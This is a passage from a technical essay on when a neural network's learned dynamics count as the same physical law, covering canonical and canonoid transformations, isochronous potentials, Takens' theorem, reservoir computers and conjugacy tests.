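If one can solve the first equation for P, these two equations define a map from (q, p) to (Q, P). This map preserves area. Changing from the mixed pair (q, P) to (q, p) multiplies areas by ∂p/∂P, and changing from (q, P) to (Q, P) multiplies them by ∂Q/∂q. Both factors equal ∂²F/∂q∂P, so (q, p) and (Q, P) assign the same area to every region.

The function F = qP gives the identity, and F = qP − q³/3 gives Q = q and P = p + q². No function of q and P can produce the swap Q = p, P = −q, because q and P are not independent under the swap. A function of q and Q can produce the swap but not the identity. Each type of generating function fails for some regular transformations, and Saltzis and Tefas (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, give this as a reason to have a network represent the transformation itself. Generating functions may also depend on time, and a later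 section shows that this can make two systems equivalent too easily.

### A harmonic oscillator that looks anharmonic

Apply Q = q, P = p + q² to a mass on a spring with H = ½(p² + q²). Since p = P − Q², the energy becomes

H = ½((P − Q²)² + Q²) = ½(P² + Q²) − PQ² + ½Q⁴,

and Hamilton's equations become

Q′ = P − Q²,  P′ = 2Q(P − Q²) − Q.

These look like the equations of a strongly nonlinear oscillator, and the orbits look nonlinear too. An orbit of amplitude 10 is a circle in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it is a thin, bent loop on which P runs from −10 to about 100 while Q stays between −10 and 10. Every orbit still takes exactly 2π, because the transformation does not change when the system reaches each state.

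The term −PQ² causes this. Without it, the energy would be ½(P² + Q² + Q⁴), the energy of a spring that stiffens as it stretches, and the period would fall to about 4.0 at amplitude 1. Someone who fitted equations to a network's latent variables and found these cubic and quartic terms could easily conclude that the network had learned the wrong oscillator.

### Transformations that suit only one Hamiltonian

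Saltzis and Tefas use a common textbook definition of a canonical transformation as one that preserves the form of Hamilton's equations for any Hamiltonian. This is slightly looser than the condition on M because, as *Canonoid transformations and master symmetries* (2013) points out, it also allows transformations that multiply all areas by the same nonzero constant r. For example, doubling q and leaving p unchanged gives a new Hamiltonian of 2H. Here "canonical" always means r = 1.

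A canonoid transformation keeps the form of Hamilton's equations for one particular Hamiltonian, and possibly for no others. The lecture notes *Mecanica Clasica (Classical Mechanics)* give an example from the physicist J. Hurley. A free particle has H = p²/2m. Let Q = q and P = p², and consider only positive momenta. The function K = 2P^(3/2)/3m then gives

∂K/∂P = √P/m = p/m = Q′ and −∂K/∂Q = 0 = P′,

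so Hamilton's equations hold. But the transformation multiplies areas by 2p, which varies from state to state.

The same transformation fails for a spring with m = 1. There Q′ = √P and P′ = −2Q√P. If some K produced these equations, ∂Q′/∂Q would equal ∂²K/∂Q∂P and ∂P′/∂P would equal its negative, so the two would add up to zero. They add up to −Q/√P, so no such K exists.

With two degrees of freedom, a change of scale can be canonoid without being canonical. If two masses on identical springs are uncoupled, doubling only q₁ gives equations with the Hamiltonian 2H₁ + H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are the energies of the two oscillators. If a third spring couples the masses, no Hamiltonian gives the new equations, because doubling q₁ makes the force of the first mass on the second differ from the force of the second on the first.

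A network trained on one system gives evidence about only one Hamiltonian. If its latent dynamics satisfy Hamilton's equations for some Hamiltonian K, this therefore shows at most that the translation from physical states to latent states is canonoid. Showing that the translation is canonical requires checking that it preserves phase-space areas.

### Action and angle

A closed orbit encloses an area, and its action J is that area divided by 2π:

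J = (1/2π) ∮ p dq.

For a unit mass on a spring of frequency ω, the orbit with energy E is an ellipse with half-axes √(2E)/ω and √(2E). Its area is 2πE/ω, so J = E/ω.

Action determines the period through a short geometric argument. Take two neighbouring orbits whose energies differ by a small amount dE, and follow the strip between them for a short time dt. Hamilton's equations make a state move at a speed equal to the slope |∇H|, at right angles to the direction of steepest ascent. The piece of strip is therefore |∇H| dt long and dE/|∇H| wide, and its area is dE dt. All the way round an orbit of period T, the strip has area T dE. By the definition of action this is also 2π dJ, so

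dE/dJ = 2π/T.

The angle φ measures progress around the orbit. It equals 2πt/T, where t is the time since the state crossed a fixed starting line. The piece of strip has sides dφ = 2π dt/T and dJ = T dE/2π, whose product is again dE dt, so the change from (q, p) to (φ, J) is canonical. In these coordinates the energy depends only on J, and Hamilton's equations are as simple as they can be:

φ′ = dE/dJ,  J′ = 0.

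For the one-kilogram, half-metre rod, the action of a swing ranges from 0 to about 1.15 joule-seconds at the separatrix. The slope dE/dJ is 5.4 radians per second for small swings and falls to zero at the separatrix, where the period becomes infinite.

### Energy as a function of action

Consider the closed orbits around a single centre, by which I would mean an equilibrium like the pendulum's resting state.

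On such a region, two systems whose orbits cover the same range of actions are canonically equivalent exactly when their energy functions E(J) differ by a constant.

For one direction, a canonical map that carries one motion onto the other preserves area, so it sends each orbit to an orbit with the same action. It also turns the second Hamiltonian into one that generates the first system's motion. This Hamiltonian and the first system's own have the same slopes everywhere, so they differ by a constant. For the other direction, we can map each state of the first system to the state of the second with the same angle φ and action J. This map is canonical, and because dE/dJ is the same for both systems, the angles advance at the same rate.

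The angle is undefined at the centre, so we must check separately that the map is smooth there. Treschev (2026), in *Isonormal potentials in one degree of freedom*, considers potentials with convergent power series. For two such potentials, a canonical map with a convergent power series exists near the centre exactly when the two systems have the same Birkhoff normal form, which in one degree of freedom amounts to the function E(J).

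Since T = 2π dJ/dE and the action is zero at the centre, the curve of period against energy contains the same information as the curve of energy against action, if we measure energy from its value at the centre. The restriction to a single centre matters because a particle in a double well has three families of closed orbits, in the left well, in the right well and around both, each with its own energy curve.

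With several degrees of freedom, only integrable systems have a full set of actions. Andrew He proves that a flow which keeps every action fixed and turns each angle at a rate ωᵢ(J) is Hamiltonian only if the rates are the partial derivatives of a single function of J. For two degrees of freedom, this requires ∂ω₁/∂J₂ = ∂ω₂/∂J₁. A model can therefore have constant actions and steadily turning angles without being Hamiltonian in those coordinates.

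### Why equal periods are not enough

The Duffing oscillator is a spring with an additional cubic force. With unit constants,

q″ = −q − q³,  H = ½p² + ½q² + ¼q⁴.

The spring stiffens as it stretches, so wider oscillations have shorter periods. At amplitude 1, the action is about 0.64 and the period is about 4.77, compared with 6.28 for very small oscillations.

The map Q = 2q, P = p stretches one axis. It is a smooth conjugacy, so every orbit keeps its period, but it doubles every area. The orbit with period 4.77 now has an action of about 1.27, while the orbit with that action in the original oscillator has a period of about 4.15. The two systems therefore have different energy curves, and no canonical transformation matches them. For an ordinary spring, the same stretch would also double every action, but a different map, which is canonical, would match the two systems because all the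 spring's orbits have the same period.

It is debatable whether this should count as a difference in the law. The stretched oscillator has the same motion as the original except for the unit of length. Similarly, a two-kilogram rod swings exactly like a one-kilogram rod of the same length, but has twice the momentum, energy and action at every angle and speed. Video of the swing can't be used to tell the rods apart, so it would be unfair to fail a network trained on video for having the wrong scale of action. A reasonable test would allow all areas to be scaled by one common factor r.

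Even with this allowance, the canonical condition detects differences that smooth conjugacy misses. One example is a pendulum whose small swings have period 2π and a unit mass in the well V = q²/2 − q³/3, which escapes if its energy exceeds 1/6. In both systems, the period starts at 2π and grows without limit towards the edge of the region of closed orbits. We can construct a smooth conjugacy between the two regions by pairing orbits of equal period, then matching points on them by the fraction of the period that has passed.

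But the periods rise at different rates as the enclosed area grows. The pendulum orbit that encloses 1 percent of its region has a period about 0.32 percent above 2π, compared with 0.16 percent for the mass in the cubic well. A map that multiplies all areas by the same factor preserves the fraction of the region that each orbit encloses, so no such map can match the two systems.

### The same periods from different forces

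Canonical equivalence can also be too generous. Asorey, Cariñena and colleagues (2007), in *Isoperiodic classical systems and their quantum counterparts*, discuss two potentials for a unit mass:

½ω²x² and ω²x²/8 + α/x², with α > 0.

The first is an ordinary spring. The second confines the mass to positive x, with a repulsion near zero that grows without limit. Its equation of motion is x″ = −ω²x/4 + 2α/x³. Differentiating x² twice and using the conserved energy E gives

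(x²)″ = 4E − ω²x².

The square of the position therefore oscillates about 4E/ω² like a mass on a spring of frequency ω. Every orbit has period 2π/ω, as in the first potential. The energy curves, E = ωJ for the first potential and E = ωJ + ω√(α/2) for the second, differ only by a constant, so the two systems are canonically equivalent.

Their forces are quite different. With ω = 1 and α = 1/8, the second equilibrium is at x = 1. Half a unit from equilibrium, the spring's restoring force is 0.5 on either side, while the second well's is about 0.30 on the outer side and 1.88 on the inner side. The second potential also describes a mass on a two-dimensional spring of frequency ω/2, where x is the mass's distance from the centre and its angular momentum is √(2α).

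A result that Niels Henrik Abel published in 1826 explains the match. For a well with a single minimum, the way the period depends on energy determines only the well's width at each height. Each horizontal slice of the well can be moved sideways by a different amount without changing any period, provided the result is still a single well. Both wells here have width 2√(2U)/ω at a height U above the minimum.

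Many other wells share the spring's constant period. Gorni and Zampieri (2013), in *Global Isochronous Potentials*, give a recipe for all of them. Choose a smooth decreasing function h with h(0) = 0 that undoes itself, so that h(h(x)) = x, and set

V(x) = (ω²/8)(x − h(x))².

Choosing h(x) = −x gives the spring, and h(x) = −x/(1 + x) gives the second well above with α = ω²/8, apart from a shift in position and a constant. Another of their examples rises exponentially on one side and quadratically on the other. Asorey and colleagues show that, in quantum mechanics, many of these wells do not have the spring's evenly spaced energy levels.

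Canonical equivalence allows all this because it does not require position in one system to correspond to position in the other. Trained networks can have the same freedom. Saltzis and Tefas prove that applying a fixed canonical transformation to their model's latent variables, and changing its decoder to match, leaves its predictions the same.

The ambiguity disappears if the map must match observed positions, so that Q = q. The condition det M = 1 then implies P = p + f(q) for some function f. If the two energies are ½p² + V(q) and ½P² + W(Q), they can agree up to a constant for every p only if f is zero and W differs from V by a constant. The forces are therefore the same.

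The corresponding requirement for a network is that a fixed readout of its state gives the observed position at every moment. The disguised oscillator passes because its Q is the true position. The second well fails because its positions change over time differently from the spring's. When the readout matches the observed positions, an ordinary smooth conjugacy is enough to determine the acceleration at each position. The canonical condition then adds information about momentum, and therefore mass, but not about the shape of the force.

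### Are the reformulations one theory?

Philosophers of physics disagree about whether position should have this special status. They usually address this by comparing Hamiltonian mechanics with Lagrangian mechanics. Lagrangian mechanics describes a state by position and velocity, and derives the motion from a function L, normally kinetic minus potential energy. Physics textbooks treat Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics as equivalent.

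North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics are different theories because their state spaces have different structure. Carcassi and Aidala (2020), in *Hamiltonian mechanics is conservation of information entropy*, summarise her reasoning as being that Hamiltonian mechanics needs only a measure of volume, which constrains a space less than the measure of distance she finds in Lagrangian mechanics. She concludes that Hamiltonian mechanics is more fundamental. Swanson and Halvorson (2012), in *On North's "The Structure of Physics"*, raise difficulties for this argument and for attempts to minimise structure in general.

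It is hard to say which structure is smaller. A common method is to compare their symmetries, on the principle that more structure leaves fewer of them. In the plane, a reflection preserves distances but reverses oriented area, while the map P = p + q² preserves oriented area but not distances. Neither set of symmetries contains the other, so by this method neither structure is smaller.

Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, also considers the theories inequivalent but favours the Lagrangian one. A force changes a body's velocity directly and its position only through its velocity. Curiel proves that the structure needed for Lagrange's equations is enough to recover the space of positions. The symplectic form is not enough, because one can swap positions and momenta without changing it. Physicists avoid this problem by using only Hamiltonians that are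 the sum of a term quadratic in momentum and a function of position, but canonical transformations do not preserve this restriction. For example, the disguised oscillator's energy contains the term PQ², which the restriction rules out.

The best reply to Curiel is that the additional freedom is useful. The standard Hamiltonian for a charged particle in a magnetic field also violates the restriction, because the particle's velocity depends on its momentum minus a term from the field. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala argue that Lagrangian systems are a proper subset of Hamiltonian ones, and that Lagrangian mechanics therefore needs an additional physical condition. This reply answers the charge that Hamiltonian mechanics is defective, but anyone who makes it must still accept that the symplectic form alone does not identify positions.

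Barrett (2019), in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, argues that whether Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics are equivalent depends on what one includes in each theory. He treats a theory as a collection of models together with the maps that preserve their structure. Two theories are equivalent if one can translate models and maps in both directions without loss, keeping the same predictions. If Hamiltonian mechanics includes the division of the state into position and momentum, so that the only permitted maps come from changes of position coordinates, it is equivalent to Lagrangian mechanics wherever velocity and momentum determine each other smoothly. If it includes only the symplectic form and the energy, the usual translation is no longer an equivalence. Bradley (2025) argues that a version of the equivalence result extends to gauge theories, where velocity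 and momentum do not determine each other in this way.

The spring and the second well are the same system, apart from a constant in the energy, if every canonical map is allowed. But they are different systems if only changes of position coordinates are allowed, because such a change would have to preserve distances to preserve the kinetic energy, and no distance-preserving map carries a whole line onto half of one.

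Curiel could object that Barrett's first version of Hamiltonian mechanics obtains the equivalence by adding positions back in ad hoc. Barrett answers that "Hamiltonian mechanics" refers to more than one theory, and that choosing a standard of equivalence also means choosing which features of a theory have physical content. On that view, someone who regards the force at each position as part of the law should not accept an arbitrary canonical transformation as proof that a network has learned the law.

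## Networks with more dimensions than the system they model

The disguised spring had two state variables, like the real one, but trained networks usually have far more. Chen and colleagues' video predictor used a latent vector of up to 8,192 numbers for a pendulum whose state has two. The full latent space and the pendulum's state space cannot be topologically conjugate because a continuous map with a continuous inverse preserves dimension, as L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911.

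The network may still contain the pendulum's dynamics. One can make this precise either by comparing the pendulum with only some of the network's states or by allowing many network states to represent the same physical state.

### A spring predicted from three positions

Suppose we measure a spring's position six times per period. Each position then equals the previous one minus the one before that, as in 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. Let a network read the last three positions (x₁, x₂, x₃), oldest first, and predict

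x₃ − x₂ + bD, with D = x₁ − x₂ + x₃,

where b is a fixed number. It then drops x₁ and appends its prediction. In a real recording D is always zero, so the predictions are exact whatever b is. But the network's state has three numbers and the spring's has two.

An invariant surface is a surface of network states that the network's step g maps onto itself. Each step multiplies D by b, so states with D = 0 keep D = 0 and form an invariant plane. If b is zero, every state lands on this plane after one step. A conjugacy restricted to an invariant surface is a topological conjugacy h from the physical system onto the network's dynamics on that surface. In this example, h sends each state of the spring to the three positions that lead up to it.

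A semiconjugacy from the network to the system is a continuous map s from the network's states onto all the physical states, such that

s(g(z)) = f(s(z)) for every network state z.

The map s does not need an inverse. With y for velocity divided by frequency, as before, and b = 0, it is

x = x₃, y = (x₃ − 2x₂)/√3.

This map ignores x₁, so all windows with the same last two positions represent the same state of the spring.

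### What the two comparisons permit

A conjugacy restricted to a surface does not constrain what the network does off that surface. If b = 2, a rounding error that makes D = 0.001 doubles at every step, so D exceeds 1 after ten steps. If b = 1/2, the error halves at every step. Requiring a semiconjugacy does not rule out the unstable network either. When b = 2, sliding any window along the direction (1, 2, 4) to the plane and then reading off the spring's state gives a semiconjugacy. For predictions to withstand small errors, we have to require separately that the surface attract nearby states.

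A network can also have a semiconjugacy onto the pendulum without containing an invariant copy of it. One example is a network that stores the pendulum's starting state x₀ and a step counter n, and whose readout calculates the position at step n. The map s(x₀, n) = fⁿ(x₀) is a semiconjugacy because raising n by one applies f once more. But no invariant surface in this network is conjugate to the pendulum, because the pendulum has equilibria and the network, whose counter increases at every step, has none.

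*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) combines the two ideas by requiring a semiconjugacy only on some set of network states that the dynamics never leave. This allows a network to model the pendulum in one region and do something unrelated in another.

Every system has a semiconjugacy onto a single fixed point, so finding a semiconjugacy onto some smaller system is not by itself evidence that a network has learned a physical law. A semiconjugacy onto the pendulum cannot send every network state to the same point, because s has to reach every physical state.

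The direction of the semiconjugacy also matters, because a semiconjugacy from the pendulum to the network can merge states that the law keeps distinct. Suppose the network's only input is the height of the rod's tip. A rod that starts at angle θ with angular velocity Ω and one that starts at −θ with −Ω are mirror images, so their tips are always at the same height. The network can use one internal state for both and predict the height perfectly at all later times, even though that state doesn't encode which side the rod is on.

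### Takens' theorem

A network that receives only one quantity from a system has to recover the rest of the state from that quantity's history. Floris Takens published a theorem in 1981 on when this is possible. *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega, 2021) gives a later formulation by Huke.

Let f be an invertible rule on a closed and bounded state space of dimension m, with f and its inverse twice differentiable. Let u(x) be the number that one measures in state x. The delay map sends x to 2m + 1 successive measurements:

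(u(x), u(f(x)), …, u(f²ᵐ(x))).

The theorem assumes that only finitely many states return to themselves within 2m steps, and that the derivative of fᵏ has distinct eigenvalues at each state with a period k below 2m. The delay map is then an embedding for generic u, meaning that it is one-to-one and differentiable, with a differentiable inverse. The same holds on an attractor inside a larger space, and *Testing topological conjugacy of time series* (Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska, 2023) states the theorem with m as the dimension of the attractor.

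The number 2m + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A closed curve in a plane may cross itself like a figure eight, and a small push only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a small push lifts one strand off the other. In general, a small push can separate two m-dimensional pieces of surface if the surrounding space has at least 2m + 1 dimensions.

For a spring or pendulum, m is 2, so the theorem uses five measurements. Five are enough but often more than necessary, as Dłotko and colleagues point out. In the example above, two positions determined the spring's state. For swings of the half-metre rod, two angles are enough if they are measured less than 0.58 seconds apart, because if two rods leave the same angle at different velocities, the one with the higher velocity stays ahead for that long.

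The theorem's assumptions about periodic states matter. If we measure a spring's position every half period, we get x, −x, x, −x, and we cannot determine its velocity however many measurements we take. The theorem does not apply here because every state returns to itself after two steps.

When the delay map is an embedding, it is a smooth conjugacy between the system and the update that takes each window of measurements to the next. This update drops the oldest measurement and appends a new one, which is a function of the current window. Because the conjugacy is smooth, the update has the same eigenvalues at equilibria as the original system.

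### What "generic" means

In Takens' theorem, "generic" means that the suitable measurement functions form an open and dense set. Every function sufficiently close to a suitable one is also suitable, and an arbitrarily small change can make any unsuitable function suitable.

The height of the rod's tip is not generic, because the pendulum's mirror symmetry makes two states indistinguishable. Tilting the camera by one degree breaks the symmetry, but when the rod is 20 degrees from vertical, its measured height differs from that of its mirror image by only about 1.2 percent of the rod's length. Noise of a few percent would hide this difference in any single frame. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, stress that the theorem does not cover noise or determine which delays work best. In their illustrations, too few delays amplify the noise, while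 too many fold the attractor into a shape that is harder to model.

A generic property can also be improbable. For example, we can place a tiny open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1 so that the lengths add up to 0.01. Together, the intervals form an open and dense set, but a random number between 0 and 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of landing in it. Dłotko and colleagues give the same warning about Takens' theorem, and mention newer versions that use probability instead. These versions guarantee that the delay map is one-to-one for almost all states, but not necessarily that it is a conjugacy.

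### A transformer that reads past positions

The state of a transformer that runs on its own predictions is its window of past angles. The windows that a real pendulum can produce form a two-dimensional surface in the space of all windows. If the transformer predicts perfectly on that surface, the surface is invariant, and the delay map, which takes each pendulum state to its window, is a conjugacy from the pendulum onto the surface. This is true whatever the layers compute, so testing the windows for conjugacy would add no information beyond a perfect prediction score.

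It is less clear whether the transformer's internal vectors contain the pendulum's state. They do not have to, because the transformer can read the whole window again at every step. The last internal vector only has to contain the next angle.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They trained one-layer transformers and state-space models (networks with a linear recurrent state) to predict the next value of one variable from noisy data. They tried to recover the two unobserved variables from the output of the layer that combines information over time. The transformers started much worse than the state-space models, but the gap gradually narrowed.

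Across the trained networks, prediction quality correlated at 0.76 with how well a nonlinear decoder recovered the hidden variables, at 0.56 with how well a linear decoder did, and at 0.64 with a measure of whether neighbouring physical states stayed neighbours inside the network. Even the highest correlation leaves about 42 percent of the variance unexplained, so among imperfect predictors, a prediction score is only a rough guide to whether the internal vectors contain the state.

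### Random networks that embed a system before training

The state-space models recovered the hidden variables fairly well even before training. Work on reservoir computers helps to explain this. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with random, fixed internal connections, in which only the readout is trained. At each step it combines its hidden state z with a new measurement:

z_new = F(z, u).

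If the connections are weak enough, the effect of the network's initial state fades. After a long run, the hidden state z depends only on the past measurements and therefore only on the physical state x, so z = h(x) for some map h.

Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, proved that h exists and is differentiable for a common type of reservoir, and that h is an embedding with positive probability if the reservoir has at least 2m + 1 neurons. They conjectured that the probability is 1. Grigoryeva and colleagues proved this for random linear reservoirs and generic measurements. A window of past measurements is a linear reservoir that shifts its entries by one place and inserts each new measurement, so Takens' theorem is a special case of their result. Hart (2025), in *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers*, extended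 the result to generic nonlinear reservoirs that forget their initial states.

These theorems do not depend on training. While a reservoir receives real measurements, the physical system supplies part of the reservoir's dynamics, and a random network can track the system without having learned anything. A conjugacy test should therefore feed the network its own predictions instead of measurements.

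Hart, Hook and Dawes also studied reservoirs that run on their own. They proved that if h is an embedding, a large enough reservoir with a particular structure will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, have a linear readout that gives it an attracting invariant surface. On this surface, its dynamics are topologically conjugate to those of the original system. The theorem applies only to systems that are stable in Smale's sense, meaning that any small enough change to the system leaves its dynamics topologically conjugate to the original. A frictionless pendulum is not stable in this sense, because even slight friction turns its closed orbits into spirals.

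They tried this with a reservoir of 300 neurons trained on one variable of the Lorenz system. The reservoir did not have the structure that the theorem assumes, and they tuned it by hand until its behaviour looked right. When run on its own, it had a fixed point corresponding to one of the Lorenz system's, although the training data contained no fixed points. Three of its 300 eigenvalues there appeared to coincide with the Lorenz system's three. With so many eigenvalues, some could match by chance, but this is less likely for the two Lorenz eigenvalues that describe growth away from the fixed point, since a stable reservoir would have none of that kind. The other 297 have no counterpart in the Lorenz system and describe what happens to disturbances that push the network off the surface.

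### From perfect prediction to conjugacy

There is a general argument that perfect prediction already implies conjugacy, whatever the architecture. Let r(z) be the network's output in state z. Suppose the network first reads some measurements and then runs on its own.

The first premise is that, for every physical state x, the network can reach a state from which its outputs match the measurement in x and all later measurements.

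Premise 2: Different physical states lead to different sequences of measurements.

Premise 3: The network has no unreachable states. Each of its states is one that it reaches for some x in premise 1.

Premise 4: The network has no redundant states. Different network states lead to different sequences of outputs.

Conclusion: An invertible coordinate map carries the network's dynamics onto the system's.

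The map s sends each network state to the physical state that produces the same sequence. Such a state exists by premise 3 and is unique by premise 2. By premise 1, s reaches every physical state, and by premise 4, it never sends two network states to the same one. Taking a step from z and from s(z) removes the first entry from both sequences and leaves the rest equal, so s(g(z)) = f(s(z)).

A topological conjugacy and its inverse must also be continuous. If 2m + 1 measurements determine the physical state, as in Takens' theorem, we can calculate s(z) by running the network from z for that many outputs and decoding the physical state from them. If the network's step and readout are continuous, so is s. If the network's states also form a closed and bounded set, the inverse is continuous too.

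Even then the conjugacy may not be smooth. Suppose a quantity x shrinks to an eighth of its value at each step, while a network halves its state z and outputs z³. If z starts at the cube root of x, the predictions are perfect and all four premises hold. But a smooth conjugacy would preserve the eigenvalue at the fixed point, and here the eigenvalue is 1/8 for the system and 1/2 for the network. Smoothness fails because the output has slope zero at z = 0. To get a smooth conjugacy, we would also have to assume that the outputs respond at a nonzero rate to every small change in the network's state.

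Control theorists have a similar result for systems with inputs. They call a system a realization of the input-output behaviour it produces. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization*, call a realization canonical if it has no unreachable or redundant states, and prove that any two canonical realizations of the same behaviour are related by an invertible map that preserves steps and outputs. They also construct a canonical realization from the behaviour alone, provided the influence of inputs from the distant past fades. In this construction, two input histories lead to the same state if no future inputs could make their outputs differ. Their theorem does not require the map between realizations to be continuous.

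*Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (Sontag, 2026), a revised 1976 thesis, proves that canonical realizations are unique when outputs are polynomial functions of past inputs. For a class of continuous-time systems, *Local Nash Realizations* (2013) shows only that two minimal realizations match on open parts of their state spaces.

### Which premises trained networks break

Trained networks almost always violate premises 3 and 4. In the spring example, every window with D ≠ 0 is unreachable, and if b = 0, windows that differ only in x₁ are redundant. This barely weakens the argument, because we can discard the unreachable states and let s merge the redundant ones. The result is a semiconjugacy from the reachable part of the network onto the system. Knorozova and Ronca prove a result of this kind for systems with finite or discrete outputs.

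Premise 2 depends on the measurements and on what counts as part of the state. It fails for a network given only the height of the rod's tip. If the training data come from rods of many lengths, the length becomes a third state variable, and the number of measurements in Takens' theorem rises from five to seven. A network given too few measurements to determine the length could still score well if most of the test rods have similar lengths.

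Premise 1 is usually the one that fails most seriously. A test set contains finitely many starting states and steps, and the network's errors are never exactly zero. A network trained only on swings may be wrong about rotations, and one trained on planetary orbits may be wrong about orbits unlike those it was trained on. Small errors can also change the type of motion. If a network's pendulum loses a millionth of its energy on each swing, the network's predictions may look perfect for hundreds of swings, but the modeled pendulum has no periodic orbits and so is not conjugate to a frictionless one.

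If premises 1 and 2 hold exactly, and a few measurements determine the state continuously, the network will always pass a test for a semiconjugacy. The test can therefore add information to a prediction score only when the predictions are imperfect or incompletely tested, or when the test requires more than a semiconjugacy. For example, the leaking pendulum's eigenvalues at rest show that its swings decay, even if the test recordings are too short to reveal this. In the spring example, checking states just off the invariant plane distinguishes the network with b = 2 from the one with b = 1/2, although both predict real recordings perfectly.

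A test can also examine where in the network the physical state is. The argument from prediction constructs s by running the network forward and decoding its outputs, so the existence of s gives no information beyond the predictions. A stronger test, which a perfect predictor can fail, requires that the physical state be readable directly from one layer's activations, using a map too simple to perform the network's computation itself.

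## When an equivalence is too easy to satisfy

A match between a network and a physical system is evidence that the network has learned the physical law only if the match could have failed. A coordinate map between the two always exists if the test covers only a small patch of states, if the map may change with time, if we may choose afterwards how to measure area inside the network, or if the map may be complicated enough to compute the physics itself. Each of these results has a short proof that relies on a freedom a careful test can remove.

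### Every flow is straight away from its equilibria

If F has continuous derivatives and the state p is not an equilibrium of x′ = F(x), then by the rectification theorem there are smooth coordinates near p in which y₁′ = 1 and all the other coordinates stay constant. To construct them, we place a small piece of surface through p so that the flow crosses it. Each nearby state x lies on a path that crosses the surface at a point σ, and the system takes time τ to get from σ to x (τ is negative if x comes first). As the system moves, τ increases at rate 1 and σ stays the same, so τ can serve as y₁ and the position of σ on the surface gives the other coordinates.

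Near a state that is not an equilibrium, a smooth change of coordinates turns any smooth system into straight flow at constant speed. Any two such systems of the same dimension are therefore smoothly conjugate there, whatever their laws. The match can also extend far beyond a small patch. If x is positive and decays by x′ = −x, then y = 1/x satisfies y′ = −x′/x² = 1/x = y, so y grows exponentially. Decay and growth are therefore smoothly conjugate for all positive states and at all times. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium, −1 and 1, would distinguish the two laws, but the equilibrium is at zero, outside this region.

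Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, call a version of this result the fundamental theorem of flows, and conclude that interesting behaviour occurs only near fixed points. That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem describes only the neighbourhood of a single state. A pendulum that spins quickly all the way around stays away from both equilibria, but its rotation has a period, and every conjugacy preserves periods. The time τ cannot be a continuous coordinate on a whole periodic orbit, since it would have to increase all the way around and still return to its starting value. Andrew He cites the exact condition for straightening a whole region that the flow never leaves. Any two states in the region must have small patches around them such that the flow eventually stops carrying either patch into the other, which rules out motion that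 keeps returning.

A conjugacy test again becomes too easy to pass when the data cover only part of each cycle. In suitable units, springs of frequency 1 and 2 move around circles in phase space at rates 1 and 2. Doubling the angle around the circle turns the first motion into the second. This map is smooth and invertible on the half of phase space where the mass moves to the right, so a test that used only rightward half-swings could match a spring to one that oscillates twice as fast. Over the full circle, the map sends opposite states to the same state, so it is no longer a conjugacy.

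Requiring the map to be canonical does not help. With one position and one momentum, take Q = τ and P = H. The determinant of the Jacobian is

(∂τ/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂τ/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = (∂τ/∂q)q′ + (∂τ/∂p)p′ = τ′ = 1,

so the change of coordinates is canonical, and the new Hamiltonian is simply P. With more degrees of freedom, one can extend this pair to a full set of canonical coordinates near any state that is not an equilibrium. Every Hamiltonian is then a single momentum there.

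For a ball of unit mass in uniform gravity, with H = p²/2 + gq and no ground to hit, τ = −p/g. For a free particle moving to the right, τ = q/p. Both Hamiltonians become K = P, so the ball's states of positive energy are canonically equivalent to the free particle's rightward motion, for all time. If g = 10, a ball at the top of its flight, 5 metres up, corresponds to a particle at position 0 moving at 10 metres per second. One second later, the ball is falling through height zero and the particle has reached 10 metres. Only the ball reverses direction, but neither system has an equilibrium or returns to an earlier state, so they have no eigenvalues or periods to compare.

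A conjugacy test therefore has to cover a region that contains an equilibrium or recurrent motion. Such a region also constrains the map. As He shows, a map that carries a straight flow onto itself may relabel the paths in any smooth way and shift the starting time on each one. But a map that carries the pendulum's swings onto themselves can only slide each orbit along itself, because no two swings of different sizes have the same period. Data on projectiles, or on comets that pass the sun once, contain no recurrent motion, so a test of a network that learned from them has to require something else, such as a fixed readout that gives the observed positions.

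### Coordinates that move with the system

Hamilton–Jacobi theory, a classical method for solving Hamilton's equations, looks for canonical coordinates in which nothing moves. It allows the coordinate map to depend on time, and with that freedom such a map is easy to describe. Given the state z at time t, run the flow backwards for a time t:

Ψ(z, t) = φ₋ₜ(z).

A motion that starts at z₀ is at φₜ(z₀) at time t, so Ψ gives z₀ at every moment. Saltzis and Tefas prove that the canonical maps that stay constant along every motion are exactly those of the form Ψ₀(φ₋ₜ(z)), where Ψ₀ is a time-independent canonical map.

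At each moment, Ψ is canonical because Hamiltonian flows preserve the symplectic form. Over a short time dt, the flow has the Jacobian M = I + ΩS dt, where S is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of H. To first order in dt,

MᵀΩM = Ω + (SΩᵀΩ + ΩΩS) dt = Ω,

since ΩᵀΩ = I and ΩΩ = −I. A longer stretch of motion is a sequence of such steps.

The argument assumes that the energy function is twice differentiable and does not change with time, and that the flow is complete, so no motion escapes to infinity or reaches a singularity in finite time. The motion can be chaotic. A chaotic system lacks a full set of conserved quantities that depend only on the state, but its starting state, which can be calculated from the current state and the time, is still conserved.

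Any two such systems with the same number of degrees of freedom are therefore equivalent. For example, we can map a spring's motion to a free particle's by running the spring backward for a time t and then running the particle forward for the same time. This map is canonical at each t, and it carries every motion of the spring onto a motion of the particle. But the map itself contains all the physics, and nobody could write it down without already knowing both laws.

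A map h that does not depend on time cannot freeze a moving system. It would have to satisfy h(φₜ(z)) = h(z) for all t, which would send a whole orbit to one point, so h would not be invertible.

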